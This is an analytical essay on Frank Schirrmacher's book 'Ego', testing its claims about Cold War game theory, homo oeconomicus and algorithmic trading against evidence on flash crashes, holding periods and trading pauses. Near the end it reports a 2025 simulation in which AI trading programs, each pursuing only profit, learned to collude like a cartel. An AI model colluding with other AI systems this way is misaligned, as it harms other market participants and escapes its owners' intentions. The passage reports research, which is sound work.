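# Frank Schirrmacher on algorithmic financial markets in "Ego"

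## What is "Ego" about, and who wrote it?

*Ego: The Game of Life* is a non-fiction book by the German journalist Frank Schirrmacher (1959–2014) about economists' model of human nature and its spread into computers. According to Schirrmacher (2013), economists working for the American military during the Cold War developed a model of a person who thinks only of his own advantage and expects everyone else to do the same. He argues that this model later passed into the software behind share trading, online services and office work, and that people who live with such software have begun to behave as the model describes. Karl Blessing Verlag of Munich published the 352-page German original in February 2013, and Polity Press published Nick Somers's English translation in 2015.

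### A literary editor turns to economics

Schirrmacher came to the subject from literature. He was born in Wiesbaden and, according to the city's encyclopedia entry *Schirrmacher, Frank*, studied German and English at Heidelberg and philosophy and literature at Cambridge, and wrote a doctoral thesis on Franz Kafka. He became an arts editor at the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung (FAZ), a national daily, in 1985. Four years later, aged 29, he took over its literature section from Marcel Reich-Ranicki, the most influential critic in post-war Germany. In 1994 he became one of the paper's co-publishers, responsible for the Feuilleton, its arts and ideas pages. He had an unusual idea of what belonged there, and on 27 June 2000 he filled six pages with the letters of the newly decoded human genome, as Seibt, Augstein and Kreye (2014) recalled in *Man of the Future*.

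Schirrmacher's 2009 bestseller *Payback* was about how computers were changing people's thinking, including his own. He admitted that he had grown forgetful and distracted, and could no longer tell whether the things he knew mattered. The political journalist Albrecht von Lucke, in *Von Habermas zu Schirrmacher* (Blätter für deutsche und internationale Politik, 2014), sees in *Payback* the fear that people were losing control of their own thinking to machines, which occupied Schirrmacher for the rest of his life. In *Ego* he extended that fear to the market.

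*Ego* caused a stir partly because Schirrmacher was known as a conservative. In 2002 he had told an interviewer that any way forward lay in the free play of forces. By August 2011 he was publishing an essay under the headline "I am beginning to believe that the left is right". The Irish Times' *Visionary editor and critic of digital power* (2014) quotes a passage from the essay in which he wrote that the crisis was becoming a crisis of confidence for political conservatism. The left-wing weekly Jungle World quoted another line, which credited a decade of unrestrained financial markets with rehabilitating left-wing social criticism. So when *Ego* appeared, reviewers could treat it as a defection. The publisher of the Spanish edition quoted Der Spiegel on the cover as saying that a book like this from a respected conservative journalist showed that the critique of capitalism had reached the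 heart of capitalism.

That somewhat overstates the case. His section was already known as a liberal counterweight to the FAZ's conservative news and business pages, as The Irish Times' *Prominent German intellectual dies suddenly* noted, and there is no evidence that the business editors had changed their minds. Lucke also finds little originality in the basic thesis, since the left had complained about the triumph of economic man for decades. He does find the plot spectacular, in which the end of the Cold War puts nuclear strategists out of work and they take their mathematics to Wall Street.

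### One thesis, or two

The book has 31 short chapters in two parts. The 22 chapters of "Optimization of the game" run from a radar bunker to big data, and the nine of "Optimization of the individual" have titles such as "Success", "Re-engineering" and "You". In the preface to the English edition of *Ego*, Schirrmacher (2015) says that everything rests on a single thesis. He takes the thesis and its name, "economic imperialism", from a few "renegade economists", who mean that the theoretical models of economics now dominate almost all the other social sciences.

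He illustrates it with a favourite example from popular economics. A nursery introduces a small fine for parents who collect their children late, and the parents come even later, because they find the fine worth paying and infer from its size that lateness is not a serious offence. Schirrmacher does not dispute the finding, but he is bothered that readers enjoy seeing all of daily life broken down into such anecdotes, each explained by self-interest.

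Schirrmacher's declared thesis, which is about academic disciplines, is narrower than the argument he builds on it. Sociologists can borrow economists' equations without making anybody selfish, so his argument also needs the claim, made in the same preface, that the models turn people into the selfish people they describe. Sociologists of markets call this effect performativity. Schirrmacher calls the economy in which it happens "information capitalism", meaning one that reads, predicts and prices what people think and do. The claim about people makes the book alarming, and it could be wrong even if the claim about disciplines is entirely right.

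In the English edition, Somers mistakenly has Schirrmacher say that the crisis inspired the book "not by its social but rather by its economic manifestations". In the German, he says that the social manifestations prompted him to write, not the economic ones. The German must be right, because a few lines later he calls money, profit and the Lehman bankruptcy the simple side of the question.

### The radar crews

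The main story opens in the early 1950s, somewhere in America, behind metre-thick concrete. Air-surveillance crews watch radar screens for blips that might be Soviet bombers, but they cannot stay alert. One officer, who came through the Second World War unhurt, breaks his leg on the way to the coffee machine. Others fall asleep, and some are too dazed to answer questions. The military calls in economists, psychologists and sociologists from the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked largely for the armed forces. They conclude that the machines are hypnotising the men.

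According to Schirrmacher, the researchers then used cameras controlled by punched cards to record the men's faces every thirty seconds. They also photographed the screens every twenty minutes and charted the crew's movements around the room every hour. They found that many of the soldiers thought of the screen as a kind of telescope for viewing the world. To keep them awake, the researchers taught them to see a card player instead, as if they were playing poker for their lives. A blip might be an airliner or a bomber posing as one, and the crew could not know the opponent's plan, but they could assume that he meant to trick them.

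Schirrmacher writes that the only safe assumption about a bluffing opponent was one economists already knew from markets, that to act rationally is to act in one's own interest. Computers then worked through the consequences, including what the Russians would do if they knew that the Americans knew their plan. In his account, the machines did this all day long, and the people beside them learned to think the same way. A way of keeping tired men awake became, in his words, "a stealthy, decades-long training in egoism".

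This is an excellent image, and much of the book relies on it, but the argument has a gap. It is prudent for a crew to suspect an enemy air force of deception, and they could do so all week without coming to suspect their colleagues or their wives. Schirrmacher asserts that the habit spread from the bunker to everyone else, but the story shows only how it might have started. He also liked grand phrases. The German text quotes a judgement that the birth of this thinking was one of the greatest breaks in the intellectual history of the West, while the English edition has "a key transition in American intellectual history".

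Critics called Schirrmacher paranoid. He replied in DW's *Digital disobedience* (2013) that describing paranoia is different from suffering from it, and that he was describing the paranoia of the systems. Software has no fears, but the remark makes sense if it means that the people who design such systems write rules that treat every signal as a possible deception.

### Game theory and rational choice

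The poker lesson draws on two bodies of theory that are worth distinguishing, although Schirrmacher treats their names as nearly interchangeable in the preface.

Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose outcome depends on what others choose. The Israeli game theorist Ariel Rubinstein explained it through a game of hide and seek in the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung (2013), in Schirrmacher's own section, weeks after *Ego* came out. A cruel ruler hides in one of four castles on a river, one gilded and three white, and his pursuer can attack only one. If the ruler favoured any castle, a pursuer who guessed this would go there and catch him more often. He therefore does best to choose at random, giving each castle one chance in four, and by the same reasoning so does the pursuer. The theoretical chance of capture is therefore 25 per cent. When students played the game, about 40 per cent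 on each side picked the white castle in the middle, and the pursuer succeeded about 30 per cent of the time.

Rubinstein concluded that game theory does not describe how people actually behave. He compared it to a collection of fables and said that in almost forty years he had not found a single use for it in his daily life. Game theory is also older than the Cold War, though Schirrmacher writes that the economists around RAND invented it. The mathematician John von Neumann proved its first major theorem in 1928, and he and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published the field's founding book in 1944. RAND later provided money and computers for the work and applied it to the conflict with the Soviet Union.

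Rational choice theory explains behaviour as the consistent pursuit of preferences, whether or not an opponent is involved. Someone who prefers the train to the bus, and the bus to driving, should also prefer the train to driving. Given the fares and the timetable, the theory predicts how that person will travel. The preferences need not be selfish, since one may be to give an elderly neighbour a lift. Schirrmacher complains that theorists explain such kindness as self-interest. If a stranger hands you ten euros, or the Russians propose disarmament, the theory as he presents it can explain the gesture only by what the giver gains. He adds drily that such a theory always works. This is a fair criticism of the crude version, because an explanation that fits every possible act does not explain any of them. It applies less to economists who let preferences include other people's welfare.

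### From homo oeconomicus to Number 2

Economists use the term homo oeconomicus for a person who pursues only his own advantage and calculates how to get it. Schirrmacher is more sympathetic to this concept than the book's reputation suggests. He calls homo oeconomicus an Enlightenment figure, useful for designing social contracts that do not depend on everyone agreeing about truth and beauty. He also writes that "The problem is not the simplified models" and that every economist would admit that the assumptions about people are simplifications.

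Schirrmacher's concern is what happened to the model afterwards, and he renames homo oeconomicus "Number 2" once computers have brought it to life. After the Second World War, economists stopped asking what motivates people and asked how people would have to behave for the formulas to work. They then reduced a person to a list of preferences and a rule for getting as much as possible of what was on it. This model suited the new computers very well, since they were poor at psychology and very good at maximising profit. There was little resistance, he adds, because modern people were no longer sure who they were.

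Schirrmacher says that without the computer, Number 2 would have remained only a theory. The reasoning is roughly that a reader can disagree with a textbook and carry on as before, but when a program ranks, recommends, bids or refuses based on its assumptions, the person at the other end has to deal with the result whether or not those assumptions fit. His examples are the preferences that Google and Facebook set for their users and those that stock exchange algorithms set for a trader. The usual objection to homo oeconomicus, that real people are more generous and more muddled, therefore doesn't refute his argument, and he agrees with it. But he also has to show that the programs really do contain this model and that people conform to it.

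Schirrmacher draws on four writers in particular. For his moral verdict on homo oeconomicus, he quotes Lynn Stout, a law professor specializing in corporate governance and financial regulation, who called it a sociopath in 2008. He takes the phrase "after the fall" from the economist and philosopher John B. Davis, and uses it for the moment when the model lost its innocence. Schirrmacher dates that fall in two steps, first the military and scientific computers of the 1950s and then the mass-market machines of the early 1980s. Davis also describes post-war economists in an "arms race" of mathematical technique that ended with individuals as merely "mathematical objects". From the French sociologist Michel Callon, whose first name is misprinted as "Michael" in both the German and English editions, Schirrmacher takes the word "performative" for models that create the reality they model.

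The fourth, the anthropologist Caitlin Zaloom, is the only one he uses for first-hand observation of a market. She worked as a trader for two years to study the trade, and Schirrmacher says she describes "exactly" what the radar crews went through. In his summary, traders concentrate on constantly changing numbers and treat every transaction as a move in a game, with bluffs and surprise attacks. He presents this as the fully automated world of trading, but the traders he describes are people training themselves to read a screen, so the parallel with the bunker holds best where a person is still watching the screen.

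### Programs that trade

Immediately after Zaloom, Schirrmacher makes the boldest factual claim in the opening chapters. He writes that hedge funds use the game theory of the Cold War, and that whole departments of investment banks use it with computers to work out what rival traders intend. He attaches no note to either statement.

Algorithmic trading ordinarily means buying and selling in which a program decides the timing, price or size of orders. Most of it is routine. Suppose a pension fund wants to sell 78,000 shares. If it offers them all at once, buyers will see a large seller in a hurry and lower their bids. So the fund uses a program that sells 200 shares a minute through the 390 minutes of a New York trading day. The program only has to divide the shares evenly over the day, without modeling what other traders think. But the fund is still hiding the size of its sale, and Schirrmacher's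 preface describes finance algorithms that disguise share deals in this way from "predatory" ones that try to detect them.

High-frequency trading is algorithmic trading in which programs place and cancel orders within fractions of a second. A firm might offer to buy a share at $10.00 and sell it at $10.01, earn the cent when both offers are accepted, and revise the two prices thousands of times a day as other orders arrive. People can't approve each revision, so they set the rules and limits beforehand and can step in only after the orders have gone out.

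## In what sense did he think markets run themselves, and was he right?

The blurb of the German edition of Schirrmacher's book says that the great game of life "runs without us". His opening chapters make a more careful case. Traders at their screens, like poker players, can see each other's moves but not the reasons for them. Guessing those reasons is profitable, so banks and funds write programs to do it, and rivals write programs to mislead those programs. The exchange of bluffs becomes so fast that the decisions "can only be done by computers". From then on, programs respond mostly to the output of other programs. Schirrmacher largely leaves the reader to infer that last step. He then quotes a remark that mainstream economics strips the individual of everything but "automaton-like choice", and asks what happens if reality becomes "precisely this automaton".

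In his preface, Schirrmacher seems to take back the claim that markets run themselves. He writes that the computer is "innocent" and that everything depends on who has it and what they use it for. If that is right, a market of computers is only a market of their owners, and it can't run itself any more than a fleet of lorries can. The two passages are compatible only if one separates what a single program does from what many programs do together.

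### Three harmless rules

Suppose a share trades at $100, and every sale of 10,000 shares lowers the price by $1 because the buyers nearest the current price have then bought all they wanted. Three funds each use a program to limit their losses. The first program sells 20,000 shares if the price falls to $99, the second sells 20,000 at $97, and the third sells 30,000 at $95. A charity then sells 10,000 shares to pay for a new roof. The price falls to $99, so the first program sells and lowers it to $97. The second then lowers it to $95, and the third to $92. The charity's sale alone would have lowered the price by $1, but the programs increase the fall to $8, and it may all happen before anyone notices.

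The charity wanted a roof and the funds wanted to avoid large losses, but nobody chose $92, so it can't be quite right that everything depends on the user's purpose. The owners have lost control over the combined outcome and, while the fall lasts, the chance to reconsider. They keep control over the rules, which they chose and can change tomorrow. The Deutsche Bundesbank (2016), Germany's central bank, drew a similar boundary when it wrote that algorithms increasingly replace people in the immediate decision about which security to trade, when and at what price.

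Schirrmacher can defend this kind of autonomy, but some readers thought he was claiming more. The introduction to The Corner's *Angela Merkel is only buying time with her European policy* describes a world in which "only automatic machines manage stock and exchange markets". More soberly, the sociologist Prokop (2014) points out in *Kritische Theorie des Gelds* that there is no information capitalism with a brain of its own, and takes Schirrmacher to mean that fast computers have turned business and politics into one big game of poker.

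Even so, the market in the example is not the automaton that the economists' model assumed. Homo oeconomicus would have asked why the price was falling and bought once he found that the only cause was a charity and its roof. The three programs made no calculations about the other participants. In 2013 Schirrmacher's arts pages printed a similar argument by Yvonne Hofstetter, who ran a data systems company, under a headline about the systemic risk of stupidity. In the passages that Prokop quotes, she accepts that fast programs can steady a market by buying and selling when others won't. But she worries about how unintelligently they interact when they all rush for the same opportunity, and thinks they could cause a crash from which markets would not recover so quickly. She also notes that the American options market alone publishes up to six and a half billion prices a day, too many for people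 to keep up with.

### The predators

Deception does occur. For example, if a pension fund sells 200 shares a minute all day, a faster firm can easily spot the pattern, sell first and buy back later at a lower price, at the pensioners' expense. Large investors responded by hiding their orders. According to *Is high-frequency trading inducing changes in market microstructure and dynamics?* (2010), high-frequency firms' use of the signals in large orders drove many of those orders into "dark pools", private networks that report a trade only after it has happened.

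"Predatory algorithms" take smaller sums than their name suggests. Golub, Keane and Poon (2012), in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, cite an estimate that fast traders earn more than $233 million a year by trading with slower ones at prices worse than the best on offer. American share trading runs to tens of trillions of dollars a year, so this is roughly ten dollars per million traded. The estimate covers only one of several tactics. But Golub and colleagues also list studies in which automated trading narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices, which saves ordinary investors money.

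The argument became public in 2014, when Michael Lewis's *Flash Boys* accused fast traders of systematically ripping off everybody else. But Arthur Levitt, a former chairman of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), saw no evidence that average investors were worse off (Fortune, 2014). Levitt had consulted for a large high-frequency trading firm for some years, so his opinion deserves less weight. Even if fast traders were cheating other investors, that would not show that markets were out of control.

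### Did the programs come from the Cold War?

Schirrmacher's claim that hedge funds trade on Cold War game theory requires a historical link between the two, usually said to be the physicists who moved to Wall Street when the Cold War ended.

Physicists did go to Wall Street, but some of them went too early to fit this story. Emanuel Derman, a particle physicist, joined Goldman Sachs in 1985, four years before the Berlin Wall fell. More followed after 1993, when Congress cancelled a giant particle accelerator in Texas. But much of the work banks gave them was pricing options. An option is the right to buy or sell something later at a price agreed today, and in 1973 Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published a formula for its value. They treated the share price as moving at random, like a speck of pollen in water, and their equation is closely related to the one for the spread of heat, which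 physicists learn to solve as students. The poker lesson from the radar bunker doesn't apply to this work, because the formula assumes random prices and includes no opponent.

Option theory helped to cause the stock market crash of 1987. In the 1980s finance professors used the theory to develop a strategy called portfolio insurance, in which a fund sells more and more as prices fall. On 19 October 1987 many funds followed this rule at once, and their selling helped to bring the Dow Jones index down by 22.6 per cent in a day. At the time, people still carried out many of the orders by telephone.

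High-frequency trading has yet another origin. Fortune describes David Whitcomb, a former finance professor, as quite possibly its father. His firm, Automated Trading Desk, used regression, a standard statistical technique, to predict share prices a few moments ahead. Changes in the law mattered at least as much as the mathematics. *Is high-frequency trading inducing changes in market microstructure and dynamics?* traces the opportunity for such trading to American rules of 1998 and 2005, which gave electronic trading systems access to wider markets and left speed as the main limit on profit.

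Game theory did enter finance, through a model the economist Albert Kyle published in 1985. In it, a trader with private knowledge hides his orders among everybody else's, and a dealer adjusts prices because such a trader may be present. Anyone who designs a program to disguise a large sale is working on a version of Kyle's problem, so game theory describes part of what trading firms do to one another. But Schirrmacher's history of where their programs came from is mostly wrong.

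### Twenty-two seconds

The journalist Jens Berger's review of *Ego* reports two figures from the book that make the automaton sound very close. One is that investors now hold a share for 22 seconds on average. The wording matches a passage from Scott Patterson's *Dark Pools* (2012), reprinted in Broadsheet.ie's *Gone In 22 Seconds*. Patterson puts the average holding time at four years at the end of the Second World War, eight months in 2000, two months in 2008 and 22 seconds in 2011, "at least according to one professor's estimate".

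A writer for The American Prospect (2013) called Patterson to ask who the professor was. It was Michael Hudson, an economist at the University of Missouri, Kansas City, who had said in an interview on 1 January 2011 that the average had "gone up from 20 seconds to 22 seconds" over the previous year.

The 22-second figure cannot be right. A New York trading day lasts 23,400 seconds, so if the average share changed hands every 22 seconds, investors would trade the entire stock of every company more than a thousand times a day. The New York Stock Exchange's figure for 2010, given in *Why Hair-Trigger Traders Lose the Race* on the columnist Jason Zweig's site, is a turnover of 110 per cent for the whole year, or an average holding period of about 11 months. That figure leaves out trading in the same shares elsewhere, and other estimates are shorter, though still several months. Germany's Federal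 Agency for Civic Education, the bpb, puts the average at just under four months in 2008 and six in 2022. Reuters calculations in Lincoln Daily News' *Buy, sell, repeat! No room for 'hold' in whipsawing markets* give five and a half months for American shares in June 2020.

An average holding period of seconds is plausible only for particular firms. In 2010 a similar claim circulated online, with 11 seconds instead of 22, and *No, Average Stock Holding Period Is Not 11 Seconds* (2010) objected that no data supported it. Washington's Blog, in *70% Of All Stock Market Trades*, points to a likely source for this market-wide figure. The founder of Tradebot, a high-frequency firm in Kansas City, had told students in 2008 that his own firm typically held stocks for 11 seconds.

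According to PolitiFact, the average holding period on the New York Stock Exchange did fall, from eight years and four months in 1960 to a year and two months in 2000. But high-frequency trading took off only after that, so fast programs can't have caused the drop.

### Nearly 19,000 crashes and spikes

Berger's other figure, of almost 19,000 ultrafast price jumps between 2006 and 2011, is sound. It comes from Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012), in *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*. They searched share prices for runs in which the price moved at least ten times in a row in the same direction and changed by more than 0.8 per cent in total, all in under a second and a half. They found 18,520, or about a dozen per trading day.

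The time limit matters because it leaves people little or no time to react. A chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds to realise that her king is in checkmate, and most people take about a second to notice a signal and react. The sizes of the jumps that lasted longer than a second followed a power law, as ordinary market swings do. As the team included shorter jumps, the fit broke down at around 650 milliseconds for crashes and 950 for spikes. Johnson and colleagues take this as the point where people can no longer take part and only programs are trading.

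They explain the change with a model in which N traders watch the last m price movements, each either up or down, and act on the patterns they see. There are 2^(m+1) possible strategies. With a memory of three movements there are 16, so if there are 100 traders, about six share each strategy and they buy and sell in crowds. With a memory of ten movements there are 2,048 strategies, and crowding is rare. Very fast programs have to be simple and can't use much memory, which puts them in the crowded case. Price swings there grow in proportion to N, so doubling the number of traders doubles the swings. In the uncrowded case they grow roughly with the square root of N, so doubling the number of traders increases them by only about 40%.

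This was about the best support Schirrmacher could have found in 2013. But the traders in the model look at recent prices and follow whichever of their rules has been doing well, without any cunning or guessing at anyone's intentions. The crashes happen because too many of them choose the same rule.

Golub and colleagues offered a more mundane explanation later that year. They examined 5,140 of these events from four especially volatile months. American rules require traders to respect the best price on every exchange, but do not protect the orders queued behind it. With an "intermarket sweep order", a broker can take the best price on every exchange and fill the rest of a large order at successively worse prices on one exchange, even when better prices remain elsewhere. On 7 October 2008 the price of Goldman Sachs shares fell 1.6 per cent in less than 400 milliseconds, in 58 trades, 57 of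 which were marked as sweep orders. Golub and colleagues attribute 68 per cent of the events to such orders and another 5 per cent to the exchanges' automatic routing. They could not classify the rest.

Johnson and colleagues had doubted that a quirk of regulation was to blame, because upward jumps were about as common as crashes. That is a good argument against blaming a rule that applies only to falling prices, but not against blaming sweep orders, which can buy as well as sell. If Golub's team is right, most of the events resulted from human decisions, because regulators wrote the rule and traders chose the order and set its price limit. Ordinary investors have no access to sweep orders, and Golub and colleagues thought high-frequency traders were the likely culprits, though they admitted they were speculating. They also found that the jumps harmed the market, widening the gap between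 the best buying and selling prices from 0.24 per cent of the share price in the minute before a jump to 0.58 per cent in the minute after.

Newer data make the trader's identity look even less important. Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, studied 100 heavily traded American shares and found 526 such events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. On 28 January 2021 alone there were 492 of that year's events, 444 of them in American Airlines, during a rush of buying that squeezed investors who had bet against certain shares. Much of that buying came from small investors who were encouraging one another online.

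In both years, the biggest jumps tended to come with little trading, and the gap between buying and selling prices widened before the jump began. Henrichs and colleagues conclude that the main cause is a thin order book. Somebody cancels waiting orders, so few are left to trade against, and the next order to arrive moves the price a long way. A person can cause this as easily as a program can. But their price data don't identify the traders, so they can't show who cancelled the orders, and they cite a figure that algorithms already handled 92 per cent of American share volume in 2019.

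### The afternoon of 6 May 2010

Investigators could see who had traded in the flash crash of 6 May 2010. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which oversees American futures markets, published a joint report that autumn. A mutual fund had started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell contracts equal to 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency firms bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. In one stretch of 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts and ended up with only about 200 more than they had started with. The regulators called this a game of hot potato. The reselling raised the trading volume, which made the fund's program sell faster.

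The Dow Jones index fell 900 points in less than five minutes and, as Golub and colleagues recount, regained most of that in the next fifteen. In the futures market, the fall ended when the Chicago exchange's own software paused trading for five seconds. Buyers came back, and the price began to rise.

Andrei Kirilenko and three co-authors, including Albert Kyle, who developed the 1985 model, examined the futures market's audit records. They found that the high-frequency firms had not triggered the crash but had made the swings worse by the way they responded to the selling. Nanex, a market data company, disputed the fund's role. It concluded that most of the fund's sales came after the price had hit bottom, and that delayed price data and a flood of quotes had caused the trouble.

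The market also had a predator of just the kind Schirrmacher's preface describes: Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London. The public did not hear of him until 2015, after Schirrmacher's death. Sarao used a program that placed very large sell orders to make other traders think a big seller had arrived, and kept changing the orders' prices so that they would not be filled. He pleaded guilty in an American court in 2016. How much his orders contributed to the crash is still disputed.

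Schirrmacher is right about this case insofar as no one decided to crash the market. But several people made decisions that led to the crash, and the fund made a plain mistake in choosing a program that ignored the price. A pause of only five seconds then turned the market round.

### Pauses and kill switches

Regulators have since made such pauses routine. Under rules that American exchanges began to apply in 2013, shares in large companies can't normally trade more than 5 per cent away from their recent average price. If the price stays at the limit for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes. In the example of the charity's roof, the pause would come at $95, before the third program sold, and somebody would have time to find out that nothing was wrong with the company. The whole market stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls by 7 per cent, as it did on four days in March 2020.

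Germany brought in a law on high-frequency trading in May 2013, three months after *Ego* appeared. Since 2018, European Union rules have required firms to test their trading programs, cap the orders they can send, and keep a switch that cancels all their orders at once. For *Die Algorithmus-Polizei*, an article in the business daily Handelsblatt, Holtermann and Kröner (2019) visited the Frankfurt exchange's data centre and asked what other industries could learn from the way exchanges police algorithms, whereas Schirrmacher had presented the stock exchange as a warning to the rest of society.

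Trading pauses have their own faults. On 24 August 2015, American exchanges paused trading almost 1,300 times, which made it hard to price funds that held the paused shares. Pauses also do little about slower declines. The Deutsche Bundesbank observed that some high-frequency firms are especially active when markets are volatile and can then strengthen the existing trend.

### Programs that find their own rules

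In all these cases a person wrote the rule that the program followed. With machine learning, a firm gives the program a goal and data, and the program arrives at a rule that the firm may be unable to explain. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), Winston Wei Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji had such programs trade against one another in a simulated market. Each program pursued only its own profit and could not communicate with the others. They came to trade less aggressively than they would have under competition and earned more as a result, much as a cartel would.

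Schirrmacher's preface would lead readers to expect betrayal rather than collusion, since it presents betrayal as the rational move between players who can't talk to each other. But these programs are a better example than the flash crash of his idea of a market that runs itself, because nobody planned the collusion or gave a careless order.

Learning programs may also turn out too much alike. If many firms train them on the same price history, or use the same few commercial models to read the news, one surprise could make even elaborate programs all sell together. The programs in Johnson's model crowd in a similar way, but they do so because they are too simple to differ. Since firms keep their models secret, nobody might notice the similarity until the programs were all selling.

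## Do automated markets make people more selfish?

Schirrmacher worried less about share prices than about what people outside finance might learn from the trading floor. He writes in his preface that people in a business deal or at an auction take it for granted that the other side may try to cheat them, but he objects to friends, colleagues and job applicants having to live with the same expectation. He blames the programs that now sort information at work and between friends as well as on stock exchanges, because they are built on the assumption that people are selfish in all these settings.

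Schirrmacher claims more confidently in the original German than in Somers's English translation that this assumption influences people. Somers writes "It would appear" that people who meet this way of thinking change their behaviour, but Schirrmacher wrote "Es hat sich herausgestellt" ("it has turned out").

### Feelings priced like shares

According to Schirrmacher, the information economy puts a value on feelings, trust and social contacts just as it does on shares. He treats Wall Street bonuses, virtual medals and Facebook likes as rewards of the same kind, and says people respond by inventing profiles for the personnel department or the bank.

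Online advertising comes closest to a literal case. When someone opens a web page, software can auction its advertising space in about a tenth of a second. A bidder who guesses that the reader is getting married may pay several times the usual price, so a guess about someone's feelings has a price that moves with demand. But nobody can buy or sell a Facebook friendship, and for most things on Schirrmacher's list the market is a metaphor.

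Economists use "information market" in another sense, which Schirrmacher does not discuss in his opening chapters. Cherry and Rogers (2006), in *Markets for Markets*, use it to mean a prediction market, where people trade contracts whose payoff depends on a future event. Suppose a contract pays $1 if a certain candidate wins, and costs 60 cents. Anyone who thinks she has an 80 per cent chance of winning expects to make 20 cents and buys, which pushes the price up. Greed thus leads traders to reveal what they really believe, whereas in Schirrmacher's information economy it makes everybody bluff.

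He had a better example from the office. In March 2013 the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung printed a short piece, signed "schi." and so probably by Schirrmacher, beside Rubinstein's article on game theory. It describes Cataphora, a company that used game-theoretic models to look for the "true intentions" behind the e-mails of its clients' employees. The radar crews had likewise tried to work out what the Russians intended. Employees who know about such software have good reason to word their e-mails carefully, but that makes them cautious rather than selfish.

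Schirrmacher also cites *The Lonely Crowd* (1950), in which the sociologist David Riesman complained that modern people had become radar operators of their own lives, constantly picking up signals from others and adjusting to them. Riesman wrote this before people used computers at work or to keep up with friends, so at least some of the behaviour must have a cause other than computers.

Yvonne Hofstetter made a similar argument that June in *Ein totalitäres System*, an article in the FAZ's Sunday edition (Hofstetter, 2013). She describes "agents", programs that their makers train like pets, with rewards and punishments, until the programs find the best solution to a task. She thinks these programs are spreading from the stock exchange into everyday life and forcing people to maximise their own advantage.

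Hofstetter's most detailed example is a plan to reduce lorry traffic in large French cities. Each lorry carries a tablet running an agent that bids for parcels based on the lorry's position, costs and load and the traffic ahead. The most economical bid wins, and the driver follows the route he is given. Hofstetter says this makes him part of the machine. He no longer chooses his route, but he has no more reason to be selfish than before, and the agents' competition serves a public purpose.

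Her argument is better supported when she discusses deceptive trading programs such as Sarao's. She can well imagine the same methods being used in daily life but gives no example. As a remedy, she proposes research into cooperative acts, such as voluntarily giving something up, because a system built on the assumption that everyone seeks an advantage may be unable to respond to them.

### The prisoner's dilemma

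Schirrmacher writes that the new economy "loves" the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two people who cannot talk to each other may each gain by betraying the other. In a lecture on the evolution of cooperation, Diekmann (2015) gives it the following payoffs, with A's points first:

| | B cooperates | B betrays |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A betrays** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 5 points for betraying him and 3 for cooperating. If B betrays her, she gets 1 point for betraying him and none for cooperating. A therefore does better to betray B whatever he does, and the same is true for B. If both betray, they get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

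Schirrmacher quotes the verdict that betrayal is "the rationally sanctioned norm" in this game. That is true if the players meet only once. Diekmann also considers players who meet again, for whom the answer can change. Suppose each round is followed by another with probability w, and each player cooperates until the other betrays him, and never again after that. Steady cooperation is worth 3 + 3w + 3w² + ... = 3/(1 − w). Betrayal brings 5 points once and 1 in every later round, or 5 + w/(1 − w). Cooperation is at least as good as betrayal if w is one half or more. Colleagues and friends usually expect to meet again, so even Number 2 would have a reason to treat them decently.

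Game theorists also object that payoffs, like preferences, can include other people's welfare. Suppose the points are euros and A cares about B's euros as much as her own. If B cooperates, she now values cooperation at 6 and betrayal at 5. If he betrays her, she values cooperation at 5 and betrayal at 2. She does better to cooperate either way, so the dilemma disappears. The same is true if she cares just over two-thirds as much about B's euros as about her own. *Spieltheorie*, lecture notes from the University of Stuttgart, makes a related distinction between the rules of a game, which include the payoffs, and assumptions about how people play it, which are worth checking by experiment.

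The Konstanz economist Friedrich Breyer defends homo oeconomicus in a similar way. His *Wozu der Homo Oeconomicus gut ist* replies to Dennis Snower, the president of the Kiel Institute for the World Economy, who had called in 2014 for a rethinking of economics. Breyer says that the model only requires people to be rational, and that many economists include altruism and fairness in their models. They assume selfishness when designing institutions, but as a worst case, because society needs rules that work even if people are not angels.

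Schirrmacher's opening chapters suggest a reply. A textbook can leave open what a player values, but a programmer has to specify it, and will choose profit because that is what computers handle best.

This is a good answer for trading programs, but elsewhere it confuses the owner's profit with the user's motives. An online shop's program maximises the shop's profit, so it has to predict what customers will buy, including presents for their grandmothers. The shop would lose money if it assumed that customers only bought things for themselves. *Wo endet das Leben eines Konservativen*, in Politische Studien, criticises Schirrmacher for remaining abstract about the people who operate the machine. If he had looked at them more closely, he might have noticed the difference between the owner's profit and the user's motives.

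He could have challenged Breyer's worst case more strongly. The story of the nursery fine comes from a trial by the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini at ten nurseries in Haifa. Six of them introduced a fine for lateness, and the number of late parents there roughly doubled and stayed high after the fine was dropped. A rule that appealed to the parents' self-interest had made them less considerate. This is some of the best evidence for Schirrmacher's thesis, but he uses it only as an example of what annoys him.

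Rubinstein only partly supports Schirrmacher's case. The piece signed "schi." credits him with warning that applying game theory leads to permanent mistrust. But in the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung, Rubinstein himself writes that he would no more hire a game theorist as a strategic adviser than replace judges with logicians. If he is right, banks can hardly be using the theory to work out what their rivals are thinking, though they may still do damage by trying. He also points out that people, unlike stones and butterflies, can understand predictions about themselves. Publishing a prediction can therefore make it false as well as true. For example, readers who learned which castle most students had picked in his game of hide and seek would choose differently.

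### A formula that changed its market

Andreas Haaker notes that critics call homo oeconomicus unlike real people but also say the model encourages people to be selfish. Both can be true if people come to resemble the model only in part. Schirrmacher goes further in a passage quoted in Tafner's *Die Angst des Königs vor dem Schachmatt* (2020). He says that an age of self-fulfilling prophecies began long ago, and asks how anyone can live undamaged in a society that equates reason with self-interest.

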